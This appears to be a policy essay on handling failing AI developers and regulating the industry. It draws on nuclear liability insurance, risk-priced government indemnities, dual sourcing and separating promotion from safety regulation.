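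The US Air Force once depended on Pratt & Whitney alone for the engines in its F-15 and F-16 fighters, and was unhappy with the engines' reliability. In 1984 it split its orders between Pratt and General Electric, giving General Electric about three-quarters of the first year's engines. Competition led both companies to offer better warranties.

Governments are more likely to lose a second supplier in quiet years than in a crisis. In 2011 the Pentagon cancelled a second engine for its newer F-35 fighter. Finishing the engine would have cost nearly $3 billion more, and cancelling it left Pratt & Whitney as the only supplier again.

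An AI customer's second model has to be ready for use. The agency in the earlier example would lose $6 million by switching. If it gave a fifth of its work to a rival and kept the rival's model tested and connected, switching might cost $1 million, and its main supplier could demand only that much extra. But the agency would have to pay for two sets of tests and train its staff twice. Two suppliers also give little protection if they rent from the same data centres or depend on the same investors.

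### Letting developers fail without selling them to Big Tech

The Open Markets Institute wants failing AI companies to go through Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which it considers too slow for banks but adequate for technology companies. It would direct public aid to workers, retirees, insurance policyholders and people facing higher electricity bills. To prevent another bubble, it would stop companies from inflating their earnings through circular deals, close the loopholes that let them hide debt in shell companies, and make large private firms disclose as much as listed ones.

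The institute also notes that rescues can fail. The United States helped its airlines after the September 2001 attacks, but over the next several years nearly every major airline went bankrupt or sold itself to a larger rival to avoid bankruptcy.

The institute's most disputed proposal is to stop the technology giants from buying OpenAI, Anthropic or the neoclouds in a fire sale. Acharya and Yorulmazer's work on banks suggests that outside buyers would probably pay less for a failed developer than a rival would. The institute replies that takeovers within an industry make about 30 percent of employees redundant on average, often beginning with the engineers who keep services running. A sale to Google might therefore disrupt hospitals that rely on those services, as well as reduce competition. Ramzanali suggests that the government turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud, but the government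 would have to find the money to run it.

Others think the country must not let the industry shrink. In November 2025, weeks after he ruled out a bailout, Sacks wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of economic growth and that "We can’t afford to go backwards." The institute goes too far in calling AI neither strategically important nor vital to the economy, given how US forces used Claude in the war with Iran. But an important technology can survive the bankruptcy of a company that makes it.

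### Compulsory insurance and the Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s American companies hesitated to build nuclear plants because one accident could have ruined them. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit their liability and guarantee some money for victims. Operators now buy $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With roughly 95 reactors, the total cover is about $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, although Congress has promised to consider further compensation.

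The insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and no accident has required payment from the second layer. The Fukushima disaster cost about ten times what both layers together could pay.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for AI. A developer would be liable for catastrophic accidents involving its models even if nobody could prove carelessness, and victims could not sue anyone else. The law would cap the developer's liability in return, and would require it to buy insurance. Trout later added that the insurance should cover only catastrophes and come from one specialised insurer or a mutual owned by the developers. He would not let a developer insure itself through its own subsidiary, because the risk would stay inside the company.

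Trout expects such an insurer to act partly as a regulator. Nuclear insurers send their own engineers to inspect plants, because there are too few accidents to calculate premiums from past claims. When warnings about one company were ignored, the nuclear industry's joint inspection body shared them with the company's board and the government, and the chief executive lost his job.

Trout argues that a liability cap that appears to favor developers can also help victims if insurance is compulsory, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a developer has $100 billion, a $200 billion cap with compulsory insurance gives victims more than unlimited liability without insurance. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a model bill that would make developers liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause. Victims could claim the full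 amount from any developer involved, and a company that released its weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

The bigger problem is finding enough cover. Commercial insurers might provide about $20 billion for one company, so most of a $200 billion cap would have to come from elsewhere. Nuclear operators can share losses among 95 reactors, but there are far fewer AI developers. If five of them had to raise $16 billion, each would owe $3.2 billion, perhaps just as investors were leaving the industry. Trout also acknowledges that insurers sometimes underprice policies to win customers, or accept paperwork as proof of safety. Such poor supervision could leave a developer less careful than it would be without insurance.

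### A government indemnity with a price based on risk

For disasters too large for insurers, Trout wants the government to provide the cover and charge developers for it in advance. This would reduce charity hazard, because developers would pay for help they can now expect for free.

The US government once sold nuclear operators this kind of cover, but it based the fee on a plant's maximum power output, so a careful operator paid the same as a careless one with a plant of equal capacity. Trout would instead charge developers for each large training run based on the chance that the resulting model causes a disaster.

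If experts put that chance at 2 percent and the harm at $500 billion, the fee would be $10 billion. A safety measure that halved the risk would cut the fee by $5 billion, so the developer would buy it whether it cost $0.8 billion or $2 billion, even if it hoped to be rescued later.

Estimating the risk is the hard part, since developers know most about their models and want low fees. Trout would survey many experts, including developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The main part of the score is

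ln(share who gave that answer ÷ share that people predicted)

If 30 percent of respondents choose the answer "between 1 and 2 percent" but respondents predicted that only 20 percent would, everyone who chose it scores ln(1.5), or about 0.41. People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, so an honest answer is more likely to turn out more common than predicted. To remove the temptation to cheat, the government could ignore a developer's own estimate when calculating its fee.

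Some of the revenue would go to safety research. Under quadratic financing, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the government adds $12 million, and the project gets $16 million. If a single developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. This rewards research that several companies find useful.

The main weakness is that nobody can check the estimates against a record of past disasters, and an error of one percentage point would change the fee in the example by $5 billion. Developers would also press hard for a discount, because a $10 billion fee is more than the cash Anthropic's operations produced in the first nine months of 2026. Governments often give way in good times. From 1996 to 2006, for example, most US banks paid nothing for deposit insurance because the insurance fund seemed large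 enough. So a government that cannot take back a rescue promise in a crisis may also fail to charge for it beforehand.

### Separating promotion from safety

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and decided whether plants were safe. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1996 Congress also removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation, though the law still requires the agency to consider the industry's development.

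The separation removed one reason for leniency but left others, as Boeing's influence over the FAA showed. In 2001, NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so engineers could check for cracks. The commission let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the desire to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced the decision to allow the delay.

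A president can also weaken a separate regulator. In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners.

For AI, the US Commerce Department combines several of these roles. It promotes American technology abroad, controls chip exports, holds the government's Intel shares and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. A bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress would add to the department's power. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, independent evaluators would work under the department, possibly paid by developers, and only the department could ask a court to halt a dangerous model. If it held back to avoid harming an American company, no other agency could go to court in its place.

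Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a separate Department of Artificial Intelligence that would have to approve advanced systems before developers could deploy them. According to the Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, their bill would also ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until the department had written its rules, but it had little chance in the Republican Congress. Congress could create a separate regulator without the ban or the pause.

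An independent body can do little without staff and authority. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI and found that the centre could not block a release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so understaffing would weaken the test's restraint on developers. But the institute thought government testers might work faster than a new industry of private ones, because there are only about five leading developers.

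A strict regulator could also do economic damage. The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *What Should Be Done* argues that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up. If that period lasts 20 weeks, a four-week delay uses up a fifth of it. The argument is strong when officials delay one company's model, but weaker when every developer faces the same delay, because competing models arrive later too.

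### Agencies that own shares

US law bars officials from handling matters that would affect their own investments, but it does not stop the Commerce Department from making export rules that affect Intel, whose shares the department holds. A new law could bar any agency from regulating a company whose shares it holds, and move the shares to a separate fund.

Britain tried something similar after it rescued the banks RBS and Lloyds in 2008. It put its shares in a new company that was supposed to manage them at arm's length from ministers, while a different body supervised the banks. Ministers still intervened, and in 2013 a parliamentary commission called the arrangement a fig leaf for government control.

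The same could happen in the United States, where the fund's managers and most regulators would answer to the same president. Moving the shares would remove the conflict from one department but not from the government as a whole. The conflict would matter more if Congress followed Ramzanali's advice and took shares in exchange for relief, since the government would then own part of the companies it most needed to watch. Congress could require the fund to sell within three years, but officials might then delay costly safety rules until after the sale.
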